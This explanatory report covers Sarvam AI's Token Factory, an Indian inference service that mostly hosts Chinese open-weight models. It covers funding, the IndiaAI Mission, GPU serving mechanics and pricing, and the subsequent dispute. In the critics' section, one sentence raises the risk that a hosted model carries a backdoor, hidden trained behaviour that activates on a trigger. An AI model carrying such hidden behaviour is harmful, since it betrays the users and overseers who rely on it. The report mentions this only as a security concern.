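# Sarvam AI's Token Factory and the dispute over hosting Chinese AI models in India

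## Sarvam, the IndiaAI Mission and the events of November 2026

Sarvam AI, a company in Bengaluru, builds artificial intelligence (AI) models for Indian languages. It trained its main model, Sarvam 105B, on computer chips that the Indian government subsidised through the IndiaAI Mission, a programme to reduce the country's reliance on foreign AI. On 16 November 2026 Sarvam launched Token Factory, a paid service that runs this model and several foreign ones on machines in India. Bordoloi (2026), in *Sarvam AI Offers Chinese Models*, counted eight models in the catalogue, six of them Chinese and one Sarvam's own. An online backlash followed within days. On 25 November the senior civil servant at the Ministry of Electronics and Information Technology (MeitY), which oversees the mission, told reporters that the ministry saw no misuse of its support.

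### The company and its funding

Pratyush Kumar and Vivek Raghavan founded Sarvam in 2023. Junior VC's *Can $1.5B Sarvam be India’s Intelligence Infrastructure?*, a profile on an investment blog, dates the founding to August, when Kumar left the Indian Institute of Technology Madras and Raghavan gave up advisory work. The company sells speech recognition, translation, document processing and conversational agents across 22 Indian languages, according to *Sarvam has India's AI edge, but can it survive Big Tech's shadow?* (Dhruvaraj, August 2026). Several of its customers are very large or close to the state. Aadhaar, the national identity system, uses Sarvam's technology for voice services in ten languages, and the insurer SBI Life is rolling out Sarvam's conversational agent to 80 million customers. In late October, Sarvam announced a joint framework with the headquarters of India's integrated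 defence staff for adopting AI in the army, navy and air force.

Sarvam's revenue is still small. Dhruvaraj puts it at ₹1.5 crore (₹15 million) for the 2025 financial year and ₹45.1 crore (₹451 million) for 2026. Investors have covered the gap between revenue and spending. They include the venture firms Lightspeed and Khosla Ventures, the Indian IT-services company HCLTech and the chipmaker Nvidia.

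Press accounts of the 2026 funding round disagree about its size and date, though less than they first appear to. Business Today's *Sarvam's Vivek Raghavan on why sovereign AI is no longer optional* (16 June 2026) reports a $300 million raise led by HCLTech. Free Press Journal's *Centre May Take 1-2% Stake In AI Startup Sarvam* gives the same sum at a valuation of $1.5 billion. Dhruvaraj reports a first close of $234 million led by HCLTech, then a $75 million extension from Nvidia, for a total of about $309 million and a valuation of $1.51 billion. The $300 million in the other two reports is therefore the rounded total.

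The date is less certain. *Sarvam faces backlash for offering Chinese AI models on its platform* (2026), a Bloomberg report of 19 November carried by Business Standard, places the $1.5 billion valuation in April. Most likely, the investors had agreed on the price by then and the company announced the raise by mid-June. Including the roughly $40 million it raised earlier, Sarvam's total funding is about $349 million.

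### Models, weights and who runs them

A language model consists of a large set of numbers called weights, or parameters. The "105B" in Sarvam 105B stands for 105 billion parameters. During training, a computer repeatedly adjusts these numbers as it processes an enormous amount of text. Inference is running the finished model to answer requests. Both training and inference need GPUs (graphics processing units), chips that do many calculations at the same time.

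Models process text in tokens, each often a word or part of one, and sellers bill for the tokens that go in and come out. Customers' software usually reaches a model through an API (application programming interface), a fixed format for sending a request and receiving the answer. Business Standard's *Explained* (2026) describes Token Factory as a single API for many models, which Sarvam runs and charges for by the token.

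All the foreign models in Token Factory are open-weight, which means their developers have published the weights. Anyone with enough GPUs can download and run such a model, subject to its licence. Some developers instead keep their weights private and sell only access to their models.

An Indian bank that wants to use a model from DeepSeek, a Chinese developer, could buy access from DeepSeek. Every prompt would then go to machines that DeepSeek has chosen, and DeepSeek would see the text, collect the fee, and be able to change or withdraw the model. If the bank instead downloaded the weights and ran them on its own GPUs, the prompts would stay inside the bank. DeepSeek would not need to know that the bank was using the model and could not switch off the bank's copy, but the bank would have to buy the hardware and keep it running. The weights are the same in both cases, so the downloaded model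 would retain whatever DeepSeek trained into it.

Inference platforms exist because most companies do not want to run a GPU cluster. Token Factory customers send their text to Sarvam's machines, where Sarvam runs the downloaded weights. They are still trusting an outside company with their data, but the company is Indian and the machines are in India.

### The IndiaAI Mission and the Sarvam models

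India came late to building its own large models. *India Pushes to Build Indigenous AI*, an article from the education company DeepLearning.AI, points to low spending on research (0.65 per cent of gross domestic product, against 2.68 per cent in China) and a technology industry built on selling services instead of products. Indian AI start-ups raised $780.5 million in venture capital in 2024, while American ones raised $97 billion. The article adds that several Indian AI leaders were encouraged by DeepSeek, which had built a leading model for far less money than its international competitors.

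The government responded with the IndiaAI Mission, which it approved in 2024 at about $1.2 billion (₹10,372 crore, according to Business Standard's *Govt likely to push for use of domestic AI models*, 2026). The mission aims to strengthen domestic AI capacity and curb reliance on foreign technology, according to *Sarvam did not misuse IndiaAI Mission support over Chinese model row* (2026), an ANI report carried by webindia123. It pays part of the cost of GPU time for companies that build models in India. Kumar counts about 20 start-ups receiving this support.

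Sarvam was the first start-up that the mission selected, according to NVIDIA's *Sarvam Brings Sovereign AI to 1.4 Billion People*. The selection is usually dated to April 2025. Envisioning's *Sarvam AI Sovereign Language Models*, an entry in a technology-tracking database and not the strongest source, gives that date and says Sarvam was assigned to build the country's first homegrown "sovereign" large language model. Sovereign AI roughly means a country's ability to build, run or control the AI it depends on. A country can have one of these abilities without the others, and much of the later dispute is about which of them sovereignty requires.

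On 18 February 2026, Sarvam unveiled the models Sarvam 30B and Sarvam 105B at the India AI Impact Summit in Delhi. "Today we show we can bring our own AI to a billion Indians," Kumar told the audience, in remarks reported by Outlook Business and ThePrint. Sarvam then published the weights on Hugging Face, the main international site for sharing models, and on AI Kosh, the mission's repository.

The company trained both models from scratch. A cheaper and very common way to make a "new" model is to download another developer's weights and train them further, but the result inherits most of what it knows from the original developer. Sarvam AI's *Open-Sourcing Sarvam 30B and 105B* reports that the company trained the larger model on 12 trillion tokens and the smaller on 16 trillion, covering code, web text, mathematics and the ten most widely spoken Indian languages. Two further stages followed,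 one using curated examples of good answers and one rewarding the models for correct results. The company did all of this in India, on computing power that the mission provided. Sarvam also designed its own tokeniser, the component that cuts text into tokens, so that Indian scripts would take fewer tokens per word, which lowers the bill for anyone working in Odia or Santali.

In the company's own tests, Sarvam 105B generally did well against open models of similar size but clearly trailed on some benchmarks. On BrowseComp, which tests finding hard-to-locate facts on the web, it scored 49.5 against 21.3 for GLM-4.5-Air, a model of almost identical size from the Chinese developer Z.ai. On SWE-bench Verified, which tests repairing real software faults, GLM-4.5-Air scored 57.6 and Sarvam 105B scored 45.0. The Token Factory catalogue now includes newer GLM models.

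### July to October: an inference platform in India

Sarvam was selling inference on Indian machines well before November. It held its first developer conference, Epoch, in Bengaluru at the end of July. *Sarvam AI Launches Platform for India-Centric AI Models* (2026), an ANI report, dates the company's announcements to Thursday 30 July. The most prominent was a plan for a model with more than a trillion parameters, again trained from scratch in India. Kanchwala's *Sarvam Bets Big On India's AI Future With Trillion-Parameter Model* also describes a new India-hosted service on which developers could run "leading AI models". Raghavan presented the service as a step towards "token sovereignty", meaning that machines inside the country would serve more of India's demand for AI computing.

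The service was called Sarvam Inference. In August Dhruvaraj described it as serving open-weight models from Indian infrastructure, and reported that Sarvam had access to about 2,000 Nvidia Blackwell GPUs and wanted 10,000.

Those models may already have included Chinese ones, although much of the November criticism treated the catalogue as a sudden change. The July and August descriptions are consistent with this but don't establish it. Sarvam's traffic soon after the launch is better evidence. Bloomberg's report of 19 November cites a company blog post in which Sarvam put its traffic on one DeepSeek model, V4.1 Flash, at more than 450 billion tokens a day. Kumar has estimated India's total consumption at a few trillion tokens a day. If "a few" means three, Sarvam was handling the equivalent of 15 per cent of national demand on a single Chinese model no more than three days after the launch.

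A new service would not pick up that much traffic in three days, so Sarvam was almost certainly running DeepSeek's model at scale before 16 November. The starting date is unclear, and Bloomberg's figure does not separate outside customers from Sarvam's own products. In November, Sarvam gave the service a new name and published a catalogue that listed the Chinese models alongside its own.

### November 2026

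The launch came at an awkward time, because Business Standard had reported on 9 November that the government might ask critical sectors such as defence and aerospace to prioritise Indian models and avoid frontier systems from foreign companies.

Bordoloi dates the launch of Token Factory to Monday 16 November. Business Standard's *Foreign AI models can turn India into a digital colony* (2026) reports that the company announced it in a blog post on Tuesday 17 November. Both dates can be correct if the service went live the day before the post. This report uses 16 November as the launch date.

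That Tuesday Raghavan also gave a keynote at the Bengaluru Tech Summit. He warned that India could become a "digital colony" if it kept renting foreign AI instead of building its own, and compared exporting Indian data and importing foreign intelligence to the colonial trade in cotton and cloth. He objected to queries leaving the country and helping to train models abroad. Business Standard covered the speech and the opening of Token Factory in the same article.

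Bloomberg reported the backlash on Thursday 19 November. Both founders had given its reporter an interview. Kumar said the company's purpose had not changed, and Raghavan said private money had paid for all the chips behind the service. Bordoloi's column, published the same day, defended the business logic but granted the critics part of their case.

On Sunday 22 November, while the dispute continued, Sarvam released an upgraded model of its own, Sarvam-105B-1711, and published the weights. Like the February model, it has 105 billion parameters, but it uses only about 10.3 billion of them for each token, which keeps running costs down. One version compresses the weights into a 65-gigabyte file, small enough for a single high-end graphics card, so a bank or a ministry could run it in its own server room. The average score across eight tests of conversational agents rose from 42.6 for the February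 version to 73.9, according to the Taiwanese report *印度 Sarvam AI 發表升級版開源模型 單張顯卡即可運行* (葉, 2026). That is about level with the 74.0 scored by Google's low-cost Gemini 3.5 Flash-Lite in the comparison cited in Kanchwala's *India's Sarvam AI Launches Upgraded 105B Model*.

Kumar answered the critics point by point in a series of posts on X, which the Indian press reported on Monday 23 November. According to Rediff's *Sarvam AI Co-Founder Counters Social Media Scrutiny On Token Factory* (2026), Kumar's main point was that Sarvam had used the mission's subsidy to train Sarvam 105B and was running Token Factory on GPUs it had obtained privately. Kumar also promised more new models within two weeks, by about 6 December.

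On Wednesday 25 November, S Krishnan, the MeitY secretary, told reporters that the ministry did not see "any misuse" of the mission's support in the new service. Krishnan based this on what Sarvam had told the ministry and on "the experience that people have", and did not mention an audit in the remarks ANI quoted. Krishnan added that several other start-ups had approached the ministry with comparable offerings, and that the government was using open-weight models internally. Support for Sarvam would continue, Krishnan said, as it worked towards the trillion-parameter model. Kumar had told the Epoch audience in July to expect that model within six months, so it is due by the end of January 2027.

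## How Token Factory runs and prices the models

Token Factory is a fairly ordinary inference platform. As Bordoloi points out, Together AI, Fireworks AI and OpenRouter already sell access to open-weight models by the token. Part of the dispute depends on facts about the service, such as how many of its models are Chinese and whether Sarvam charges less for them than for its own.

### The catalogue

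Business Standard named seven models on 20 November. Sarvam 105B is Indian and Gemma 4 31B is from Google. The other five are Chinese: V4.1 Flash and V4 Pro from DeepSeek, GLM-5.3 and GLM-5.3 Flash from Z.ai, and Kimi K3.1 Pro from Moonshot AI. Alibaba's Qwen brings the total to eight, which matches Bordoloi's count.

Sarvam AI's price list, *Pricing, Credits & Rate Limits*, confirms the figure of six. It also supports the figure of eight if each model that writes text is counted once. The list has 13 language-model entries, but two are separately sold variants, a chat version of Sarvam's 105B model and a faster version of DeepSeek V4.1 Flash. Three others don't write text. Sarvam Prism and Clef return probabilities, and Google's EmbeddingGemma 2 turns a text into a list of numbers, which is useful for search.

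A customer who signs up today can use five of the eight models: Sarvam 105B, Gemma and three Chinese models, DeepSeek V4.1 Flash and the two GLM models. These five are "serverless", meaning that anyone with an API key can call them. DeepSeek V4 Pro, Kimi and Qwen require what Sarvam calls provisioned throughput. The customer contacts Sarvam, which sets up capacity for that customer's workload and then switches the model on for the organisation.

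Sarvam's documentation also shows when the Chinese models arrived, which the press reports of July and August did not make clear. Sarvam AI's *August 2026* (2026) release notes record that the company introduced GLM-5.2 and Gemma 4 31B that month in a beta open only to approved customers. DeepSeek V4 Flash joined the beta later. Further release notes record that Sarvam replaced Kimi K3 with K3.1 Pro and withdrew two MiMo models from the Chinese phone maker Xiaomi. Sarvam was therefore serving a Chinese model to selected customers about three months before the backlash.

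During the beta, Sarvam steered customers towards its own model. Sarvam AI's *Open-Source Models* recommended Sarvam 105B for Indian languages and for the best reasoning, and suggested the foreign models only for things Sarvam 105B could not do, such as accepting images or reading more than 128,000 tokens at once. GLM-5.2 could do one of these and Gemma the other. DeepSeek V4.1 Flash now accepts images and reads up to 1,048,576 tokens at once.

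In *DeepSeek V4 Flash*, a documentation page from the beta, Sarvam AI said it would support logins, billing, rate limits and availability, but that it did not tune or evaluate the model.

### One request, from the customer to the GPU

Suppose an insurer uses DeepSeek V4.1 Flash to check claims. Each request starts with the same 90,000 tokens of policy wording and instructions, followed by 10,000 tokens describing the claim. The model replies with a 2,000-token assessment.

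The insurer's software sends the text to Sarvam's address, along with an API key and the name of the model. Token Factory's API is OpenAI-compatible, meaning that a request has the same fields as one to OpenAI, so software written for OpenAI needs little more than a new address, key and model name. Sarvam AI's *DeepSeek V4.1 Flash 1017* points to migration guides for customers of OpenRouter, Fireworks AI and Together AI. To switch the insurer between models in the catalogue, such as from DeepSeek to Sarvam 105B, a programmer changes one field and perhaps a few settings.

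The server checks the customer's key, remaining credit and rate limit before a GPU does any work. A pay-as-you-go customer can send 50 requests a minute to DeepSeek V4.1 Flash. On the Growth plan, which costs ₹49,999 a month, the limit is 1,000. The Growth limit for Sarvam 105B is only 300, which Sarvam attributes to the model's "compute requirements". This reason is slightly odd, since 105 billion parameters is not large for this catalogue. The number of GPUs Sarvam has assigned to each model may explain the difference better.

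The request then passes through three layers of software, which Business Standard describes as a control plane, an inference engine and a cache. The control plane chooses which machines handle the request and adds or removes capacity as demand changes. The engine runs the model on those machines, and the cache stores work from earlier prompts so that the engine does not have to repeat it.

### Prefill and decode

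The engine handles the insurer's request in two phases. In prefill, it reads the whole prompt and stores intermediate results for every token. In decode, it generates the answer one token at a time, using those stored results at each step. It has to generate the tokens in order because each one is part of the input for the next.

The two phases strain a GPU in different ways. A GPU has to fetch numbers from memory before it can calculate with them, and either step can slow it down. NVIDIA rates one of its Blackwell GPUs at 8 terabytes of memory traffic per second and up to 20 quadrillion calculations per second on 4-bit numbers.

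Sarvam 105B is a mixture-of-experts model, which means most of its parameters sit in separate blocks, called experts, and each token passes through only a few of them. The 10.3 billion parameters it uses per token take up about 5 gigabytes at 4 bits each.

A Blackwell GPU takes about 0.64 milliseconds to fetch the 5 gigabytes needed to write one token for one user. The arithmetic, one multiplication and one addition per parameter, takes about 0.001 milliseconds, so the chip's arithmetic units are idle more than 99 per cent of the time. Reading the stored results for a long prompt adds more memory traffic.

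In prefill, the arithmetic takes longer than reading the parameters, the reverse of decode. The GPU has all the prompt's tokens at once, so it can fetch a parameter and use it for thousands of them before fetching the next. With a prompt of 100,000 tokens, the arithmetic takes at least a tenth of a second, while reading all 105 billion parameters once takes about 7 milliseconds. Real GPUs run well below their peak ratings, and this estimate leaves out the work of relating the tokens to one another, which makes long prompts slower still. But the gap is large enough to show why computation limits prefill and memory traffic limits decode.

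A provider can't do much about the fetching, but it can share each fetch among many users, which is called batching. If 32 customers are waiting for their next token, the GPU can fetch a parameter once and use it for any of the 32 that need it. The Indian online retailer Meesho, which built its own inference platform, gives the same reason for needing specialised software, which is that GPUs may sit underused when a model writes one token at a time.

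Mixture-of-experts models need especially large batches. *DeepSeek V4.1 Flash*, vLLM's guide to running that model on its open-source engine, lists 384 experts, of which each token uses six, plus one that all tokens share. With 64 requests in progress, each of the 384 experts processes only one token on average, so the GPUs fetch many experts to serve just one request each. A service needs hundreds of simultaneous requests to benefit much from sharing the fetched experts among them.

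Batching can also cause delays. If the insurer's 100,000-token prompt reaches a GPU that is generating answers for 32 other customers, all 32 may have to wait while the GPU processes it. One remedy is to run prefill and decode on separate GPUs and pass the stored results between them. Another is to split the long prompt into pieces and process each piece alongside the answers in progress, so that prefill uses the computing capacity that decode leaves idle. According to Business Standard, Sarvam's engine separates the two phases.

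### The prompt cache

When the insurer sends its next claim, 90 per cent of the prompt is the same as before. Sarvam can keep the stored results from the first prefill, which are called the prompt cache, and start reading at the first new token.

Sarvam can reuse results only from the beginning of a prompt up to the point where it first differs from an earlier one, because the results for each token depend on everything before it. If the insurer put the claim before the policy wording, Sarvam would have to process the policy wording again for each new claim. Including the current time at the top of the prompt would have the same effect.

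A 90 per cent saving is realistic for the insurer if its claims arrive often enough. SambaNova's *Prompt caching*, documentation from an American AI chip company, puts typical hit rates above 90 per cent for sustained traffic, once a few requests have shared the same beginning. Saved results take up memory, so providers delete them after a while. Moonshot AI's *Model Pricing* gives five minutes as the default storage time on the company's own API. If Sarvam's practice is similar, an insurer with a claim every minute would nearly always find its policy wording in the cache, while one with five claims a day almost never would.

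### Why customers rent

DeepSeek V4 Pro is free to download and use commercially. According to *DeepSeek-V4-Pro Gets Refreshed*, an article from DeepLearning.AI, it has 1.6 trillion parameters and uses 49 billion of them for each token. LMSYS (2026), the group behind the open-source inference engine SGLang, says the model's experts have 4-bit weights. At half a byte per parameter, the model takes up about 800 gigabytes.

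An Nvidia H100, the company's most widely deployed GPU in India, has 80 gigabytes of memory, and the newer B200 has about 180. A customer would need ten H100s or five B200s just to hold the weights, and more memory to store the results of even a single prompt. In practice this means a server with eight B200s. Moonshot's models are larger still. NVIDIA's *Kimi-K3* (2026) lists 2.8 trillion parameters for the predecessor of Kimi K3.1 Pro. At 4 bits each, they would take up 1,400 gigabytes, nearly all the memory in the same eight-GPU server.

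The insurer would also have to keep such a server busy. With one claim a minute, it could not form batches of a useful size, and at night it would pay for idle hardware. A platform with many customers can batch their requests together and charge each for a small share of the machine.

This argument is weaker for the small models in the catalogue. Gemma 4 31B and Qwen 3.8 27B each fit on one GPU when compressed, as Sarvam 105B does, so a customer with steady traffic could reasonably run any of them itself.

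It is a little surprising, then, that Sarvam offers the two largest models only by arrangement. It probably does this because it would otherwise have to tie up whole servers for customers who might send very few requests. That doesn't explain why Qwen, one of the smallest models in the list, is on the same terms, but Sarvam may expect less demand for it.

### What customers pay

Sarvam charges separately for new input, cached input and output. At its current prices for DeepSeek V4.1 Flash, a million tokens of new input cost ₹14, cached input ₹0.25 and output ₹55. The bill for one of the insurer's claims works out as follows:

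- 90,000 cached tokens at ₹0.25 per million: ₹0.0225
- 10,000 new tokens at ₹14 per million: ₹0.14
- 2,000 output tokens at ₹55 per million: ₹0.11

The total is about ₹0.27. Without the cache, all 100,000 prompt tokens would cost ₹14 per million and the request would come to ₹1.51, more than five times as much.

The table gives the same calculation for every text-writing model, with prices in rupees per million tokens before tax.

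| Model | Developer | New input | Cached input | Output | Cost of the insurer's request | Access |
|---|---|---:|---:|---:|---:|---|
| Sarvam 105B* | Sarvam, India | 10 | 0.25 | 25 | 0.17 | Any API key |
| DeepSeek V4.1 Flash* | DeepSeek, China | 14 | 0.25 | 55 | 0.27 | Any API key |
| GLM-5.3 Flash | Z.ai, China | 13.5 | 2.5 | 45 | 0.45 | Any API key |
| DeepSeek V4.1 Flash, faster version | DeepSeek, China | 25 | 0.5 | 105 | 0.51 | Any API key |
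| Qwen 3.8 27B | Alibaba, China | 18 | 5 | 230 | 1.09 | By arrangement |
| Gemma 4 31B | Google, United States | 35 | 10 | 90 | 1.43 | Any API key |
| DeepSeek V4 Pro | DeepSeek, China | 115 | 4 | 350 | 2.21 | By arrangement |
| GLM-5.3 | Z.ai, China | 126 | 20 | 390 | 3.84 | Any API key |
| Kimi K3.1 Pro | Moonshot AI, China | 200 | 20 | 950 | 5.70 | By arrangement |

*Introductory price until the end of 2026.

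Caching saves far more on some models than on others. Cached input costs one fifty-sixth of the normal rate on DeepSeek V4.1 Flash, but two sevenths on Gemma. As a result, the insurer pays more for GLM-5.3 Flash than for DeepSeek V4.1 Flash, even though GLM-5.3 Flash has lower prices for both new input and output.

Part of the reason is probably that DeepSeek designs its models to compress the stored results. *DeepSeek-V4-Pro Gets Refreshed* reports that V4 Pro needs 10 per cent of the memory that an earlier DeepSeek model needed to store a million tokens of input. Sarvam 105B also compresses its stored results, using a method that NVIDIA compares to DeepSeek-V3's, and Sarvam charges the same ₹0.25 for both.

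Sarvam's own model only recently became the cheapest way to process the insurer's claims. An earlier version of Sarvam AI's *Pricing, Credits & Rate Limits*, with the same foreign models at the same prices, lists Sarvam 105B at ₹15 for new input, ₹5 for cached input and ₹60 for output. At those rates, the insurer's request would have cost ₹0.72 on Sarvam 105B, more than two and a half times as much as on DeepSeek V4.1 Flash.

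Kanchwala gives the output price of ₹25 in a report on the upgraded model that Sarvam released on 22 November. So for the first few days of Token Factory, Sarvam was probably selling a Chinese model for less than its own on all three rates. It is uncertain how long the new price order will last, because the discounts on both models end at the end of December and the list has no prices for 2027.

Bills can also be higher than the table suggests. DeepSeek V4.1 Flash writes out its reasoning before it answers, unless the customer turns this off, and Sarvam bills the reasoning as output. If the reasoning for a claim took 8,000 tokens, it would add ₹0.44 to the insurer's bill, bringing the cost of the request to ₹0.71.

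Hosting in India does not seem to make the models much more expensive for customers. After an update in August, DeepSeek charged $1.32 for new input, $0.044 for cached input and $3.96 for output on V4 Pro in peak hours, and half as much at other times. At ₹90 to the dollar, the peak prices are about ₹119, ₹4 and ₹356, almost the same as Sarvam's. DeepSeek's peak hours are 6.30 to 9.30 am and 11.30 am to 3.30 pm, Indian time. A company that works mainly in those hours would pay about the same to either provider, but one that processes its documents overnight would pay Sarvam roughly double what DeepSeek charges.

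### How fast the service is

Sarvam attributes the platform's speed and cost to how it directs requests to GPUs and reuses earlier prompts, according to Business Standard. The company's documentation says the standard version of DeepSeek V4.1 Flash generates about 80 tokens per second and the faster version more than 200. The insurer's 2,000-token assessment would take about 25 seconds on the standard version and no more than 10 on the faster one, at slightly less than double the price.

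Providers commonly achieve this kind of speed by putting fewer requests in each batch, so each customer pays for a larger share of the memory traffic. DeepSeek V4.1 Flash also comes with an add-on that drafts five tokens at a time. The full model can check the whole draft in one pass, so one round of memory reads can produce several tokens instead of one.

Outside measurements are scarce. Artificial Analysis, a firm that tests AI models and providers, lists only Sarvam 105B in *Sarvam*, so that source can't be used to confirm the speed of the Chinese models. Sarvam also said that it had doubled the number of tokens per second on a single Nvidia GPU for the upgraded Sarvam 105B, according to *Sarvam Unveils Upgraded 105B AI Model* (Faisal, 2026).

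The best evidence of Sarvam's engineering is an older account, published by NVIDIA in February 2026, of the two companies' work on running the smaller Sarvam 30B for voice agents. People on a phone call notice even short delays, so the engineers required that, for 95 per cent of requests, the first token arrive in under a second and each later one within 15 milliseconds. They aimed to serve as many users as possible while meeting both targets.

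The engineers ran the model with SGLang on two H100s, simulated requests averaging 3,584 input tokens and 128 output tokens, and timed each operation with 32 requests in progress. The large calculations were already efficient. Much of the waste was in the small operations between them, such as choosing which experts should handle a token. During these operations, the GPU kept starting new tasks and rereading the same data.

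The engineers merged these small operations, which cut the prefill time for one layer of the model from 3,432 to 2,575 microseconds. That is a 25 per cent cut, which makes the layer about a third faster, though NVIDIA describes it in a heading as a 34 per cent cut in time.

The team also tried both ways of arranging prefill and decode. Processing pieces of new prompts alongside answers in progress raised total throughput by 15 per cent. Giving one H100 all the prefill and the other all the decode worked better, producing each user's answer 1.5 times as fast as the original set-up. Together, the software changes doubled performance on the H100s. Moving the model to a Blackwell GPU and compressing its weights to 4 bits doubled it again, at 75 tokens per second for each user.

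NVIDIA advertises the result as a fourfold improvement. About half of that came from engineering, and the other half from a newer NVIDIA chip and the compression it makes worthwhile. The work shows that, nine months before Token Factory opened, Sarvam could run its own model well with considerable help.

It is weaker evidence about the Chinese models. Sarvam 30B fits on a single H100, so the engineers could give each phase its own GPU and avoid sending tokens between chips. DeepSeek V4 Pro needs several GPUs for each phase, so it can't avoid that traffic. The simulated calls also had short prompts, while a service that sells million-token context must handle much longer ones.

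## What the critics, the defenders and the policy sceptics argue

Sarvam's service drew more criticism than the same service would probably have drawn from an Indian cloud company with no public funding, because Sarvam had trained its main model on subsidised chips and one of its founders had spent much of the year warning against dependence on foreign AI. The critics think Sarvam should not sell Chinese models, at least not while it is the best-known beneficiary of the IndiaAI Mission. The founders and MeitY defend the service. The policy sceptics accept that Sarvam has questions to answer but mostly blame the government's AI policy.

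### The critics

The critics are hard to quote. The Bloomberg report in Business Standard mentions "a rash of comments online" but names none of the commenters, and the ANI report carried by webindia123 refers only to a backlash. The clearest versions of their case come from columnists who accept part of it and from a 2025 dispute over the same subsidy, in which at least one named critic is on record.

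The online comments seem to have mixed four objections, and an answer to one may do nothing for the other three.

One criticism is about what the public paid for. A February 2026 document from PIB, the Indian government's press office, lists Sarvam among 12 organisations that the mission chose "to develop indigenous foundational models", meaning large general-purpose models on which others can build products. The document puts the financial and computing support for Sarvam at about ₹247 crore and gives "strategic autonomy" as one reason for building such models in India. A reader could fairly ask why the company's next big product was mainly a way to buy Chinese models. Bordoloi argues that because Sarvam has a lot of government money, the public is in a way subsidising GPUs that mostly host Chinese models. The founders dispute this, saying that private investors paid for those GPUs.

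Critics can also make this objection while accepting that Sarvam's investors bought the chips. Training Sarvam 105B on subsidised hardware gave the company experienced engineers and a reputation as India's national AI builder, and both presumably help it sell Token Factory. On this view, Sarvam owes the public something for that head start.

In 2025, before Sarvam had promised to publish its models, Paras Chopra, founder of the software company Wingify, asked why privately funded start-ups could release their work openly while Sarvam, with a taxpayer subsidy, kept its own closed, according to Outlook Business' *Sarvam AI to Open‑Source IndiaAI Mission’s Foundational LLMs*. The Morning Context's *Should Sarvam AI open-source its models after getting government support?* quotes a similar complaint, which compared Sarvam unfavourably with DeepSeek because DeepSeek had published a privately funded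 model. Kumar replied that the IndiaAI Mission's support was a compute-for-equity arrangement, in which the government gets shares in return for GPU time. He also pointed to Sarvam's pledge to build public-interest applications and bring down the cost of inference in India. Sarvam then decided to publish its models.

This history is a little awkward for both sides. In 2025 critics held up DeepSeek as an example for Sarvam to follow, and in 2026 critics, perhaps different ones, complained that Sarvam was selling DeepSeek's models. Kumar can say that Token Factory fulfils the pledge about cheaper inference. But Sarvam published the models after Chopra and others complained, and by doing so partly accepted that a subsidised company has obligations that a private one does not.

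Other critics would object even if Sarvam had never taken public money. They think a national champion that resells its rivals' models has admitted defeat. Bloomberg calls Sarvam the "poster child" of India's AI effort, so if the company offers six Chinese models and one of its own, customers and investors may well conclude that Indian models aren't good enough. A developer who builds a product around DeepSeek also has less reason to test Sarvam 105B and report its faults. Bordoloi summarised the backlash as people asking whether India had missed the AI bus entirely.

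The brokerage Bernstein made the economic argument for this objection before Token Factory opened. According to Kanchwala's *India Risks Permanent Dependence On Foreign AI Tools*, Bernstein's analysts warned that India would stay permanently dependent on foreign AI unless it developed its own large language models. They thought that focusing on applications would not be enough, because control over the underlying models would decide which countries could compete, and because the United States or China might restrict access to their best models. An inference platform is open to much the same criticism as an application business. Sarvam can run DeepSeek's current model for as long as it likes, but it has no say in what DeepSeek builds next or whether DeepSeek publishes it.

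Critics also object that some of the models are Chinese. Token Factory sells Google's Gemma too, but neither Bloomberg nor ANI mentions it in its account of the backlash. Chinese technology has been contentious in India since 2020, when soldiers from the two countries died in a border clash and India banned TikTok and dozens of other Chinese apps. Bordoloi counts data security among the critics' fair points. Hosting in India addresses the fear that prompts will end up in China, but it can't rule out a backdoor, which is hidden behaviour that a developer trains into a model to appear only in response to a certain trigger. Sarvam's October agreement with the defence staff makes security a more sensitive issue, although Sarvam could work with the armed forces without giving them a Chinese model.

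Replacing the six Chinese models with six American ones would satisfy critics who worry only about China, but not those who think Sarvam has given up competing to build its own models.

The last objection is that the launch is inconsistent with Raghavan's public warnings about foreign AI. In February he told Business Today (2026) that India should treat heavily subsidised foreign AI services as "dumping", the trade term for selling goods abroad below their normal price or cost. "There should be some policy response," he said, and he asked the government to become an early customer for Indian alternatives. By June he was warning of "technological colonisation", according to Business Today's *Why India's dependence on foreign AI is raising sovereignty concerns* (2026), which presents a recent American restriction on access to advanced AI as strengthening his case. He was using the phrase "digital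 colony" by 31 October, as Hindustan Times' *Sarvam AI co-founder warns India risks becoming a 'digital colony'* (2026) shows, and he used it again in his Bengaluru keynote on 17 November, the day after Token Factory opened.

Of these remarks, the one about dumping is the hardest to reconcile with the new service. Raghavan was complaining about companies that spend billions of dollars on AI and then give it away. A developer that trains an expensive model and publishes the weights is doing something quite similar, and Sarvam now earns money from the result. An Indian company can sell access to free weights and keep the revenue, which it can't do with a free ChatGPT account, and Raghavan could point to that difference. But the free weights still compete with Sarvam 105B, and he was complaining because he wanted to protect Indian models from free competition.

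If Raghavan has been inconsistent, that would give people a reason to trust Sarvam less the next time it asks for public support in the name of sovereignty, but it would not make the service harmful to anyone.

### The defenders

"We haven't changed our motto," Kumar told Bloomberg. He said that Sarvam was still building AI models for India and would be a "full stack" company, one that trains models, runs the machines and sells services. If that was always the plan, the inference platform is part of it rather than a retreat.

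Kumar's main argument is that building models takes a lot of capital, and that revenue from selling tokens makes it sustainable. Sarvam does need the money, since its revenue is still small and its next model is to be far larger than Sarvam 105B. According to Business Standard, the company wants that model for work such as coding, cybersecurity and research on biomolecules, which it does not think small models can do. Kumar's argument depends on the platform making a profit and on Sarvam spending that profit on its own models, but his remarks to Bloomberg give no figures for either.

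His second argument, which may be the better one, is that India imports most of the tokens it uses, so many customers who use DeepSeek on Sarvam's machines would otherwise use DeepSeek or an American model hosted abroad. If so, Token Factory replaces an import and moves some of the income to India. The argument fails for any customer who would otherwise have used Sarvam 105B.

On the subsidy, Kumar replied on X that many start-ups get the mission's support, which includes a 40 per cent discount on GPU costs, and that Sarvam serves the open-weight models "without any government support".

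Raghavan defended Token Factory on data grounds, telling Bloomberg that without such a service, Indians would pay for their tokens and then "double-pay with their own data". If the insurer from the pricing example sent its claims to a developer's own servers abroad, it would pay for the tokens, and the developer might also keep the text of the claims and use it to improve its next model. Using Token Factory would spare the insurer from later paying again for a model that its own data had helped to train.

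The foreign provider gains more than its fee only if it keeps the customer's text and trains on it, which many business contracts forbid. Raghavan said only that, with models on outside servers, "data exfiltration is a possibility". Sarvam's servers are outside servers too, but the insurer could hold Sarvam responsible under Indian law if something went wrong.

His argument about data also partly reconciles Token Factory with the keynote. Raghavan told the audience in Bengaluru that Indians should not be proud of being the largest users of ChatGPT. Customers who switch to Token Factory from a foreign service stop the export of data that he complained of, but those who choose DeepSeek or Kimi are still importing intelligence, because they rent a foreign model, though from an Indian company. In the same speech he contrasted renting with building sovereign models. He said India should keep building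 because, although foreign models had become better at Indian languages, AI for India had to be native to those languages.
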